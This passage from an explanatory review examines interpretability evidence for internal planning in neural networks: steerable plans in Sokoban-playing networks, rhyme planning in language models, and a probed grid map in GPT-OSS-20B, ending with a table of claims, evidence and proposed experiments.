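Experiments can help distinguish these explanations. If the pickups stop when a researcher removes the instruction, the model was probably misapplying it. If they continue without the instruction but stop when a meaningless symbol replaces the key, they probably depend on an association. If the model still fetches the key when this takes many extra steps, a second goal becomes much more plausible. On the present evidence, an association or a misapplied instruction is more likely.

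### A plan that researchers could change

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had more success changing a network's behaviour through its decoded plan. Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The network learnt by reinforcement learning, without an explicit model of the game. Unlike GPT-OSS-20B in the grid worlds, it carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it can store a plan and act on it later.

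For each square, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had 160 parameters and received the activations for only that square. The probes did far better than ones that received the raw board.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long route, 200 for the player and 200 for a box. They added the vector that a probe had learnt for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. In the last layer it succeeded 98.8% of the time for the player and 80.6% for the box. Random vectors of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

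This establishes claim 2 for the decoded plan. It also supports claim 3, because changing a few squares led the network to follow a complete new route that suited the change. It is relevant to claim 5 because the boxes still ended up on the targets when the network had to move them there by another route.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. The network's connections extend planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove the last few steps, which lets an alternative develop. The network therefore selects between routes at run time, dropping a route because of where it leads.

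The search is far from perfect. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that six extra steps of thinking time let the network solve 6.87% of levels that it had previously failed, but made it fail 2.23% that it had previously solved. In one level, the network repeatedly put a box on a target, removed it and put another box in its place.

### Rhymes planned in advance

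Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a planned word inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote the second line of a couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this case to distinguish planning from improvisation. A model that improvises writes one word at a time and looks for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line, while a model that plans chooses "rabbit" first and writes a line that leads to it.

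In the model Haiku, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" pattern changed the line's ending. When Lindsey and colleagues injected the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. The model also changed the earlier words to prepare for the new ending. The researchers found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

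The change to the earlier words is the strongest evidence, because a pattern that only made "green" more likely as the last word would not explain why the rest of the line led up to it. The experiment therefore supports claim 3 as well as claim 2. It also gives some support to claim 4 for the earlier words, because they changed to suit the new content. It supports claim 5 only in a narrow sense, since the outcome is a single word at the end of one line.

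*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* includes this test in its definition of planning, which requires one representation to help cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. By this standard, even large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets, although they often identified a rhyme early. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering the rhyme changed the words before it more than random sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

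*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides the closest parallel to the grid-world map. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and the signal grew stronger with model size in three families of open models. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in 63% of samples (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). It had almost no effect in every other model they tested, including Llama-3.1-70B, because those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. GPT-OSS-20B may likewise carry its map at the end of the prompt but choose its moves from the grid's text.

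### The verdict on each claim

None of this shows what the map is for, if anything. That depends on training, which researchers can vary more easily in smaller models. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on routes through grids. A version that learnt to predict random walks developed a map-like code, while one that learnt to produce shortest paths relied on the directions in its input, even after further training on random walks.

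A similar experiment could test function. A researcher could train two small models from the same starting weights on the same grids, with the goal square visible to both, but make the correct move depend on the goal's location for only one model. If only that model develops a map of the goal that affects its moves, the map is probably there because it helps the model reach the goal. GPT-OSS-20B might still solve the task differently from these small models.

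| Claim about GPT-OSS-20B | Evidence | Verdict | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Its activations carry information about the grid and the next move | The probe places the goal within two steps on average; a decoder gets 66.49% of next moves right after reasoning | Established for the goal's rough position and the next move; weak for longer plans | Train probes on coordinates alone and on a network with random weights |
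| 2. Its moves depend on the decoded map | No single-layer patch changed a move in 456 runs; patches to all layers in effect swap the grid or copy the answer | Open | Move the goal in the map, at several layers and tokens, without changing the grid's text |
| 3. The map has content and can be wrong | On average, 57.9% of suboptimal moves were optimal on the map | Suggestive | Compare with maps from other grids; then correct a wrong map and see whether the mistake disappears |
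| 4. The map's content is the reason for a move | After reasoning, the map is harder to decode and the next move is easier | Open | Change the goal's position in the map and, separately, in the written reasoning, while holding the grid's text fixed |
| 5. Its moves are directed at a goal | Accuracy survives rotation and reflection; the model fetches a key that it needs, and sometimes one that it doesn't | Well supported for the goal in the prompt; weak for a second goal of getting keys | Remove the instruction about keys, replace the key with a meaningless symbol, and lengthen the detour |
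| Function: the map is for reaching the goal | No evidence from this model's training | Open | Train two small models on the same grids, with the correct move depending on the goal's position for only one |
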